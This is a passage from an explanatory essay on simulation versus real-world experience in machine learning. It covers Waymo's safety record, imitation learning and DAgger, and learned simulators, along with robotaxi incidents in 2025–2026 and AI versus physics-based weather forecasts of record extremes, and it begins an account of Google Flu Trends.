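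Comparisons based on more common crashes require far fewer miles. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that kill or seriously injure someone, and at that rate the same formula gives a requirement of only 14 million miles. Waymo's cars have had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. They have also had 841 fewer crashes with any injury than expected for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. The percentage reduction is largest for single-vehicle crashes, with 2 injury crashes against an expected 72, and almost as large at intersections, with 15 against 404. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169. These counts include crashes regardless of fault.

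Waymo made the comparison itself, but its method and the underlying crash reports are public. It weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for injury crashes not reported to the police. It could not adjust for the time of day. The more important omission, given what happened later in 2026, is freeways, where the cars have driven too little for a statistical comparison.

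Outside evidence supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles and judged most too minor for a police report. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that 64 of the more serious crashes involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles, a rate of roughly 1.3 per million miles. The institute could not calculate a rate for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports a newspaper analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as more cars went into service.

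### Why copying good drivers is not enough

Records of human driving are plentiful and contain few crashes, so an obvious way to build a driverless car is to train a neural network to imitate human drivers. The network predicts from camera images what a person would do, and the car does it. This is called imitation learning, or behaviour cloning.

Good drivers rarely make serious mistakes, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover from one. Suppose every recorded driver keeps to the middle of the lane. If a car trained to copy them steers slightly wrong and ends up half a metre to the right, its view differs from almost everything in its training data. Its next prediction is therefore less accurate, and it may drift further. The car's own actions cause this distribution shift, which would occur even if the road never changed.

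A simple case shows how fast this can get worse. A drive consists of T decisions. As long as the car is in situations like those in the records, it makes a wrong decision with probability ε. After its first mistake it is lost, and every later decision is wrong too. A mistake on the first decision spoils all T of them, one on the second spoils T − 1, and so on, so the expected number of wrong decisions is at most

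ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

With ε = 0.001, the car makes about five wrong decisions in a drive of 100 decisions and about 20 in a drive of 200. If it could recover immediately from every mistake, the numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the general result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). If the penalty for each decision is at most 1, the copy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by no more than εT². The horizon T is squared for much the same reason as in the simulation lemma: one early error can affect everything after it. This bound describes the worst case, and a copy trained on some recoveries will often do much better.

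In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Training starts with the expert's records. Then the copy drives, and the expert marks what she would have done in each situation it got into. The programmers add these corrections, retrain the copy on all the data and let it drive again. After several rounds the data include the situations where the copy tends to go wrong. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with limited added error, the copy's extra error grows only in proportion to T.

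Researchers tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game. A program that learned to drive only from a person's laps did not improve when given more of them, because the laps were so alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program no longer fell off the track.

DAgger supports part of the case for experience, because the learner has to get into its own difficulties before anyone can teach it how to get out. But a person still has to supply the correct actions. Letting a half-trained car make mistakes on a real road is also dangerous, so either a person has to be ready to take the wheel or the car has to make its mistakes in simulation.

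In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Waymo's Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale trained a network on 30 million examples of human driving, about 60 days' worth, and found that pure imitation was not good enough. They improved the network by training it on partly invented examples, made by altering the recorded drives. In some, they moved the car off its course and drew a smooth path back, which taught the network to recover. In others, they created collisions for it to learn to avoid.

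### A simulator learned from video

The simplest driving simulator replays a recorded trip and lets the software make different decisions. This works only while the simulated car stays close to what the real one did. If it brakes where the real car did not, the recorded car behind may drive straight through it, because that car's movements are fixed. The camera images also become unreliable, because the real cameras never recorded the street from the new position.

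A learned simulator can fill in what the recording lacks. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes (Waymo, 2026). Google DeepMind had trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos, most of them unrelated to Waymo's cars. Waymo then trained it further to produce what its own sensors would register, including cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

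Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change what the car does, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it had given way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also describe a change in words, such as snow or night-time, and the model generates the scene. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo would have sensed there. Quality tends to deteriorate in long scenes, which makes them harder to simulate, so Waymo built a more efficient version of the model for them.

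Waymo's examples of rare events include a tornado, an elephant in the road and a suburban street under floodwater with furniture floating in it. By then, its fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Sutton objected that a simulator is a small program describing a small world. This objection is weaker against a model that learned from far more video than any fleet could record. However, video of a flood shows what the water looks like from a car, and much less about how deep it is or when the tyres will lose their grip. Rafiee and Sutton make a similar point about watching traffic lights.

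Little published evidence shows that results in such simulators match results on the road. Waymo's announcement contains no comparison of the two. In a public competition that Waymo started in 2023, researchers simulate how the road users in a recorded scene will move over the next eight seconds, and the organisers score how well the simulations match the recording. This tests whether simulated traffic is realistic, but not whether a car that crashes once per million simulated miles would crash as often on real roads.

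Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Nobody can check these results by repeating the crashes. The best indirect check is the crash record of its cars since then, which Waymo describes as a post-release test of its whole process for deciding that software is safe. The record suggests that this process works well on city streets, but it does not show how accurate the simulator is, because the process also includes closed-course and road testing.

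### School buses

On an undivided road in Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it stops signalling. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

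Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers traced the cause in October, after noticing that more cars were passing stopped buses, and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Police issued 12 citations for the fault, and no car hit anyone.

The filing does not mention simulation. Waymo evaluates every release before deployment, so its tests either left out this situation or failed to reveal the fault. A stopped school bus is neither rare nor hard to imagine, and an engineer could have simulated one in an afternoon. But the error came from the interaction between a new prediction method and an old rule, and to catch it, someone would have had to think of testing the two together.

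The correction did not end the violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 by mid-January, although Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December. On 12 January, a car stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. According to a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), the worker answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

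In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports.

School buses are a hard case for learning from experience. Passing one illegally almost always ends without a collision, and the car arrives sooner. A car that learned only from the outcomes of its own trips would probably learn to do it more often. The useful feedback came from cameras mounted on the buses, a school district that counted violations and police who issued citations. Behdin and colleagues argue for continual learning only in systems with a trustworthy reward signal, which the car's own sensors did not supply in this case.

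### A power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and robotaxis stopped in the streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the episode among the software's problems in the city.

Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. It explained a few days later that its cars treat them as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car could also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars did this at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

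A test of a single car would miss this. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and a worker takes a minute to answer it. About 17 workers are busy at any time, so a staff of 30 is ample. If a power cut raises the rate to ten requests per car, the cars need 10,000 answers an hour and the staff can give only 1,800. Each car still behaves exactly as it did in testing, but many more of them need help at the same moment. Only a simulation of the whole fleet, including the people who support it, would reveal this distribution shift.

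Waymo said it would fix the problem by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. The cars could already recognise a dark traffic light, and Waymo did not retrain them to do so. Crowds remained difficult for the cars. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, disabled Waymos probably contributed to heavy congestion, and San Francisco's mayor asked the state for new rules on robotaxis during large events and emergencies, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

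### Floodwater and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, two months after Waymo published its simulated flood, one of its empty cars drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car's software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. Waymo described the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles.

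The car had recognised the flood, so a simulator that only improved its recognition of water would not have helped. It needed the right response on a fast road. Waymo's published simulated example was a flooded cul-de-sac, and the company has not disclosed whether it had also simulated faster roads. Its first remedy involved no learning. From the day of the incident, Waymo used weather information and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Even so, a month later it suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas, as SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports.

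Freeway construction caused the longest-running problem of the year. In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software might have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or done both.

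Waymo said in May that its cars handled construction zones safely more than 10,000 times a day. At that pace, they would have encountered construction zones about 380,000 times between the first incident and the last, and 13 failures would be about one in 29,000. That failure rate is misleading because the daily count seems to include ordinary streets, while the failures were all on freeways. The failures also came in groups. All the cars run the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too, while human drivers would tend to make different mistakes.

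The remedy changed how the software recognised construction zones and ranked them against other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and public rides returned from the end of July. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The next day another car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

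California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and the company also stopped freeway service in other states. Waymo can still test on California's freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two more recalls. One was for closed freeway lanes, a problem it had not yet finished fixing. The other was for junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This second recall followed a collision that happened after something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer it was following.

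Waymo's filings on the construction zones do not mention simulation either. After the first car entered a closed lane, a message to the others could in principle have kept them out faster, without any change to their parameters, but it would have covered only that closure. To handle new closures properly, the cars have to recognise cones and signs in arrangements they have not seen before, and after seven months and two recalls they still could not do so reliably.

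### Do simulator-trained cars refute the claim?

In the August 2026 interview, Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia Capital objected that simulator-trained cars had succeeded. Javed replied that engineers had to keep repairing the simulators based on what happened on real roads. He also asked whether the only problems worth solving are those for which somebody can first hire a large team to build a simulation. He added that a simulator maintained by people improves only when people notice that it is wrong. Sutton said that once the car actually drives, "something unexpected will happen".

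This description of the industry is largely right. In all of Waymo's incidents, the problem emerged on real roads and people designed the correction. The school-bus correction took 44 days from the first known case to begin reaching cars, and the construction-zone software took 29 days from when the cars drove between the cones in May. Both corrections proved incomplete.

The reply gives less support to the strong reading of the claim. City streets are an open environment, and software that people update in releases, after heavy use of simulation, has driven on them with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause. This record would be very hard to explain if simulators and data-derived models always failed in such places. Waymo also had many years of real driving to learn from, so the record isn't due to simulation alone. A comparable crash record from a company that had trained almost entirely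 in simulation would be a better test of Huang's objection.

Javed proposed removing the engineers and letting the agent correct its own model. On the road, this raises two difficulties that his echolocating drone does not face. A drone that misjudges a wall hits it and can learn from the collision, whereas a car that wrongly passes a school bus usually gets no sign of its mistake. Every correction may also introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did. Waymo can test a release before thousands of cars use it and can identify exactly which versions were defective. If each car updated itself continuously, there would be thousands of different versions to check, and each would keep changing.

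A learned simulator such as Waymo's removes some of the manual work that Javed objected to, since nobody has to program how snow appears in lidar data. Engineers still choose which scenes to generate and decide what the car should have done in them. The error in the flooded-road case was in deciding what the car should have done.

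## Weather forecasts from physics and from past data

A fault in a driverless car's simulator can stay hidden until a rare event exposes it. Weather forecasters also rely mainly on a simulator, but they find out within days how good each forecast was. The atmosphere seems poorly suited to simulation, because small errors grow until they ruin any forecast and because the climate is changing. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record* that heat records on land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate.

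Forecasts from simulators are good and still improving, whereas the strong reading of the claim implies that they would be unreliable. In 2025 the official US forecasts of where Atlantic hurricanes would go were more accurate than the 2020–2024 average at every lead time (the time between a forecast and the moment it describes), according to a summary by CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University.

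Weather is easier to predict than traffic because the laws of physics stay the same and a forecast doesn't change the weather. Rafiee and Sutton's argument that an agent has to act to learn the effects of its actions therefore doesn't apply.

### Why forecasts fail after about two weeks

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small difference in its starting state leads to a large difference later. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) describes how an error in the starting conditions grows until it is as large as the difference between two randomly chosen weather situations. By then the forecast is no better than using the weather from a past day picked at random.

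Suppose a forecast starts with a typical temperature error of 0.5 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and two random days at the same time of year typically differ by 8 degrees. The error grows from 0.5 to 1, 2, 4 and then 8 degrees, so the forecast is useful for

2 × log₂(8 / 0.5) = 8 days

If better instruments halve the initial error to 0.25 degrees, the forecast lasts 10 days. Each further halving adds two days, so a 20-day forecast would need an initial error of about 0.008 degrees. This would be true even if the simulator's equations were perfect. In the learned simulators of games, by contrast, errors added up because the model was wrong.

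The real atmosphere is harder to predict than the example, because errors in small, fast motions grow more quickly and then spread to larger ones. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. Each halving of the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving adds two days, the second one day, the third half a day, and so on, then no number of halvings can add more than four days in total. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) puts the usual limit for physics-based forecasts at about two weeks.

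### Correcting the simulator with observations

Forecasters can't remove this limit, but they can keep starting again from a better estimate of the present. They take the latest forecast for the current hour, compare it with new readings from weather stations, aircraft, satellites and other sources, and move it towards those readings. Then they run the simulator forward from the corrected state. This is called data assimilation, and the corrected state is called an analysis. For a single temperature, the correction is

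corrected value = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

The tracker in the world of two regions used the same formula with K fixed at ½. In data assimilation, K depends on which source is more reliable. If the two errors are independent, the best choice is

K = (forecast error)² / ((forecast error)² + (observation error)²)

Suppose the forecast is 20 degrees with a typical error of 2, and a thermometer reads 23 with a typical error of 1. K is then 4/5, and the corrected value is 22.4 degrees.

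Repeated correction limits the forecast error that chaos would otherwise amplify. If the error doubles between readings and each reading has a typical error of 1 degree, the forecast error settles into a cycle of about 0.87 degrees after each correction and 1.73 just before the next. Without further readings, it would grow from 0.87 to 28 degrees in five intervals. The corrected value is also more accurate than the thermometer alone, because the old forecast contains information from earlier readings.

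Data assimilation uses new weather readings to adjust the simulator's starting state but does not change its equations, so it is not online updating. It resembles giving a language model today's news without retraining it. The readings are still experience in the broad sense that includes observing without acting, and forecasts made without them would soon be useless.

### Forecasting probabilities

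Because the starting state is never exactly right, forecasters also run the simulator many times from slightly different states. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 15 of 50 members go above 35 degrees, the forecast probability of that happening is 30 per cent.

An ensemble can show possibilities that an average would hide. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, give the example of Typhoon Bualoi in 2025. In forecasts made a few days ahead, the members of a leading physics-based ensemble split into groups that predicted different positions for the storm. The average position could have fallen between the groups, where few members put the storm.

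One day's weather can't show whether a 30 per cent forecast was right, so researchers score many forecasts together. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the true chance is 30 per cent. A forecaster who gives 30 per cent scores 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't, for an average of

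0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

If an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 30 per cent gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecast of 50 per cent would average 0.25, and a forecast of zero would average 0.30. A score is proper if nobody can expect to improve it by giving a probability other than the true one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to a whole range of temperatures by adding up the scores for every possible threshold. To assess forecasts of record temperatures, researchers add up only the scores for thresholds beyond the old record.

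### Models trained on past weather

AI weather models replace the physical equations with a neural network. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the network learns from about 40 years of examples to take the state of the global atmosphere and predict its state 6 to 24 hours later. For a longer forecast, the network takes its own output as the next input. These models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

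The examples come from a reanalysis, which applies data assimilation to old observations to estimate the past weather at every point on a grid. The most widely used is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Where there were no instruments, its values depend heavily on ECMWF's physical simulator. An AI weather model is therefore trained partly on data that a simulator helped to produce.

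Most AI models also depend on a physical simulator each time they make a forecast, because they start from an analysis. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, point out that such models inherit any bias in the analysis, and that the latest analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old. Their Google model also uses satellite images about an hour old and makes a new forecast every hour. It still needs the analysis, so when ECMWF upgraded its physical model in May 2026, the team trained the working version on data up to the end of June and included trial output from the upgrade to give it as many examples as possible.

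The success of these models surprised people who had studied the problem. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, doubted that past weather alone could produce good forecasts. He was thinking of finding a past day like today and seeing what followed, much as the cruder simulator of the Drayton Valley water plant did. By one estimate, this method would need 10³⁰ years of records.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that AI models can learn from only 40 years of data partly because the data leave out many small, fast motions. ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, and a model that takes 24-hour steps gets no data from between those steps. The network learns the average effect of these motions on larger ones without representing the small motions themselves, so it avoids the rapid error growth that they cause.

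They tested this on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at long time steps, predicted those variables about seven times more accurately than a network trained on all the variables at short steps. They also ran four published versions of the Pangu-Weather model. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps. The one-hour version reuses its own output 24 times as often, so the buildup of errors may explain part of the gap.

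Leaving things out seems to improve forecasts of large-scale weather. This weakens one argument for experience, Sutton's objection that simulators leave out too much of the world. But the models don't behave like the real atmosphere in every respect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues made tiny changes to the starting state, the forecasts diverged far too slowly. They could even train a network to "forecast" 6.5 days into the past, which physical equations can't do because friction and mixing destroy the necessary information. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent AI models also did poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors.

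### A finding about broken records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that learn from past weather fail when the weather goes beyond anything in the past. They compared worldwide forecasts from three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with those from HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. Each model produces a single forecast without probabilities.

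A temperature in 2020 counted as a record if it was higher or lower than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid point and calendar month, and a wind speed counted if it was higher. Across all land outside Antarctica, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many of them because it covers many grid points and lasts for days.

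Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Physical equations have no such cap. The results for 2018 were similar.

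### Why an average forecast falls short

Three papers in October 2026 disputed that conclusion or how it was reached. Part of their argument concerns how the AI models learn. Many are trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose that, given everything a forecaster can know, tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees. The best forecast by squared error is the average, 39. If the old record is 39.5 and a researcher selects only the days that broke it, those days reached 40 or 42 degrees, for an average of 41, so the forecast looks 2 degrees too low. On days more than 2 degrees above the old record, the temperature always reached 42, so the forecast looks 3 degrees too low. The forecast has no cap and nobody could improve it, yet it falls further short as the margin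 over the old record grows. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that an ideal average forecast always falls short on days selected this way.

This explains the pattern that Zhang and colleagues interpreted as a cap, but it doesn't explain why HRES did better. On the record days in the example, the average forecast has a mean squared error of 5, while a physical model that picked one of the four temperatures at random would have an error of 10. A physical model would therefore need some advantage over a random pick to beat the average, even on record days.

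One such advantage is a tendency to predict extremes too often. A forecaster who always predicted 42 degrees would have a mean squared error of only 2 on the record days, but 14 over all days, against 5 for the average forecast. Judging forecasts only on days when something extreme happened rewards exaggeration, because it ignores false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted them. (This is the same Zhang who led the original study.) They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Aurora, on forecasts for 2022. The results for heat records were:

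| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that were false alarms | Records predicted for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught more of the heat records partly because it predicted so many. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the days with records, HRES generally came first, as in the original study. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, the AI models did much better than HRES at longer lead times. But that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and city officials worried about heat deaths might prefer the opposite weighting. Biegert and colleagues also found that the forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less.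 They found that most of the differences in performance came from how often each model predicted an extreme.

Exaggeration can't fully explain HRES's advantage, because HRES predicted about the right number of cold and wind records and still had the smallest errors on them. Zhang and colleagues had also anticipated the dilemma. In one check, they selected cases in which HRES and GraphCast both predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES was still more accurate.

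### Testing ensembles

A fairer test allows each model to forecast a probability. In the example, a good ensemble would give a 50 per cent chance of a record, even though its average stayed below the record. Newer AI models produce such ensembles. Zhang and colleagues had expected these models to share the weakness on records, because they were trained on the same reanalysis.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of the observed records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for the other AI model, WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was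 above every member of the physical ensemble even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles still gave such heat a substantial probability.

These percentages count only days when a record was broken, so a model could lower its figure by spreading its members more widely, which the Brier score would penalise. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24 per cent better than the physical ensemble's. Records occurred about as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, but about one and a half times as often as the physical ensemble predicted.

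Much of the physical ensemble's problem was that its members were too alike. Wessel and colleagues also tested a version with a simple statistical correction fitted to the ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019. Only 9 to 16 per cent of records were hotter than every member of this version. Its Brier score improved by 14 per cent, though it now predicted records too often. Comparing past forecasts with what happened therefore corrected part of the simulator's error without changing its physics, as we would expect on the weak reading.

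Wessel and colleagues defined a record by the years up to 2017, which isn't a strict test of extrapolation for a model trained on later years. Van Velthoven and colleagues used 1979 to 2021 instead, so that the reference period also covered WeatherNext 2's training data. They compared four AI ensembles with the physical one on forecasts for 2022, two to ten days ahead. All four did better on heat and cold, measured against ERA5 with the record version of the CRPS. At two days, they improved the score by 18 to 34 per cent for heat and 34 to 41 per cent for cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold.

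For heat, the AI models' lead grew when the researchers set the threshold further above the old record. Two days ahead, at the highest threshold they compared in detail, the gain was 55 to 62 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 28 observations, each for one grid point at one time, exceeded that threshold. The physical ensemble also predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and most of the AI models' gain came from avoiding these false alarms. For the 28 observations, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18 per cent worse than the physical ensemble's. Its better overall score therefore doesn't show that it predicted the most extreme heat well when it occurred.

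The AI models did less well on wind. Three of the four beat the physical ensemble on wind records, but two of these did not beat it for the most extreme winds ten days ahead. The fourth, a small version of the GenCast model, did worse than the ensemble throughout.

### Which record of the weather is right

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the weather that actually occurred, because nobody measured the temperature at most of the world's grid points. They usually take it from ERA5 or from the analysis that ECMWF makes for its current forecasts, which has a finer grid of about 9 kilometres. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted about 623,000 heat records in ERA5 and about 796,000 in the current analysis, but only about 317,000 appear in both.

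The choice of reference data can change which model appears more accurate. Van Velthoven and colleagues took forecasts for 2020 made two days ahead and selected the heat records in ERA5. Measured against ERA5, HRES had a typical error of 2.27 degrees and GraphCast 1.42. When the same forecasts for the same days were measured against the current analysis, the errors were 0.87 for HRES and 1.40 for GraphCast. HRES belongs to the same physical system as that analysis, while this version of GraphCast had learned from ERA5. Each model had the smaller error when measured against its own source.

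Zhang and colleagues' check on jointly predicted records has the same problem. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated it for heat, the AI models did better than HRES when scored against ERA5 but worse when scored against the current analysis.

Thermometer readings are a better test than the two analyses, although both analyses use them. Wessel and colleagues compared the ensembles with 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles still did better than the physical ensemble, but the gap was smaller. At the two lead times they checked, 50 to 52 per cent of station records were hotter than every AI member, against 62 to 63 per cent for the physical ensemble. All the forecasts were for grid points, and a single station can be hotter than the area around it.

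The original finding is best supported for wind. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi whichever analysis Van Velthoven and colleagues used. FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, showed a similar weakness with hurricanes. Chalumeau and colleagues found that it gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the physical ensemble did for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated their strongest winds.

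Google DeepMind's hurricane model was the best at predicting tracks in 2025, according to ClickOrlando's *the future of forecasting ai emerges as top hurricane model in 2025* (2026). It was leading again in September 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model also predicted tracks better than ECMWF's physical model in 2025, but showed essentially no skill at predicting hurricane strength.

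### Beyond the past data

In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the highest amount in the training data for its region. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model predicted it up to eight days ahead, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). Both models were trained on global data, so they had probably learned from similar storms elsewhere. Researchers call this translocation. Because of it, good forecasts of local records don't prove that a model can extrapolate.

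To test extrapolation, researchers have to remove every example of a kind of event from the training data. One team trained an AI model without the strongest tropical cyclones and found that it could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most powerful class. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes that result but also reports that a model that generates realistic rainstorms still produced very long and intense ones after those had been removed from its training data. However, generating a plausible storm is easier than predicting when and where a real one will strike.

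Models trained on past weather can give good probabilities for temperatures above a local record, and the April study was wrong to treat their shortfall as proof of a cap. But nobody has shown that they can forecast weather unlike anything in their training data, and the cyclone experiment suggests that they can't.

Experience would not solve this problem, because a forecaster who learns only from observations has no example of a new kind of storm until the first one arrives. A physical simulator can produce one in advance because its equations also apply to winds that nobody has measured. Zhang and colleagues suggest using physical simulators to generate such extremes and training AI models on them. Sutton calls this kind of synthetic data a mistake, but here it could supply examples that the observations lack.

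Forecasters can also combine the two approaches. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, one team ran a detailed physical model of the region and used Pangu-Weather to supply the conditions at its edges. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that this gave useful forecasts of extreme rainfall 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physical model supplied those conditions.

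## Flu estimates and sepsis alerts built from past records

Records of people are less reliable for predicting the future than records of the weather. People change what they type into a search engine, and doctors treat the patients they think are in danger, so the records depend on people's choices at the time. This caused problems for two well-known models built from data. From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from internet searches. The Epic sepsis model warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

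### How Google chose its search terms

Every week the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but the figures arrive one to two weeks late. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) tried to estimate the current level of flu within about a day by using search logs, since people with flu often search for information about it.

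The team calculated the weekly share of all searches for each of the 50 million most common searches in the United States, starting in 2003. A program then tested each search separately, without any information about which ones were related to flu. In each of nine regions, it fitted the search's share to the CDC's percentage and checked the fit on weeks it had held back.

The program ranked the searches by how well they matched the CDC's figures across the nine regions. Combining the top 45 gave the best results on the held-back weeks, and all 45 concerned flu or something related, such as cold remedies or antibiotics. Of the next 55, 19 had no connection with flu, including searches about high school basketball, which is played during flu season. Accuracy fell steeply when the team added the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

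The final model had only two adjustable numbers, a and b:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(Q / (1 − Q))

P is the proportion of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, and Q is the combined share of the 45 searches. Ginsberg and colleagues fitted the formula to 128 weeks of data from each region, or 1,152 points in all. For 42 later weeks, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

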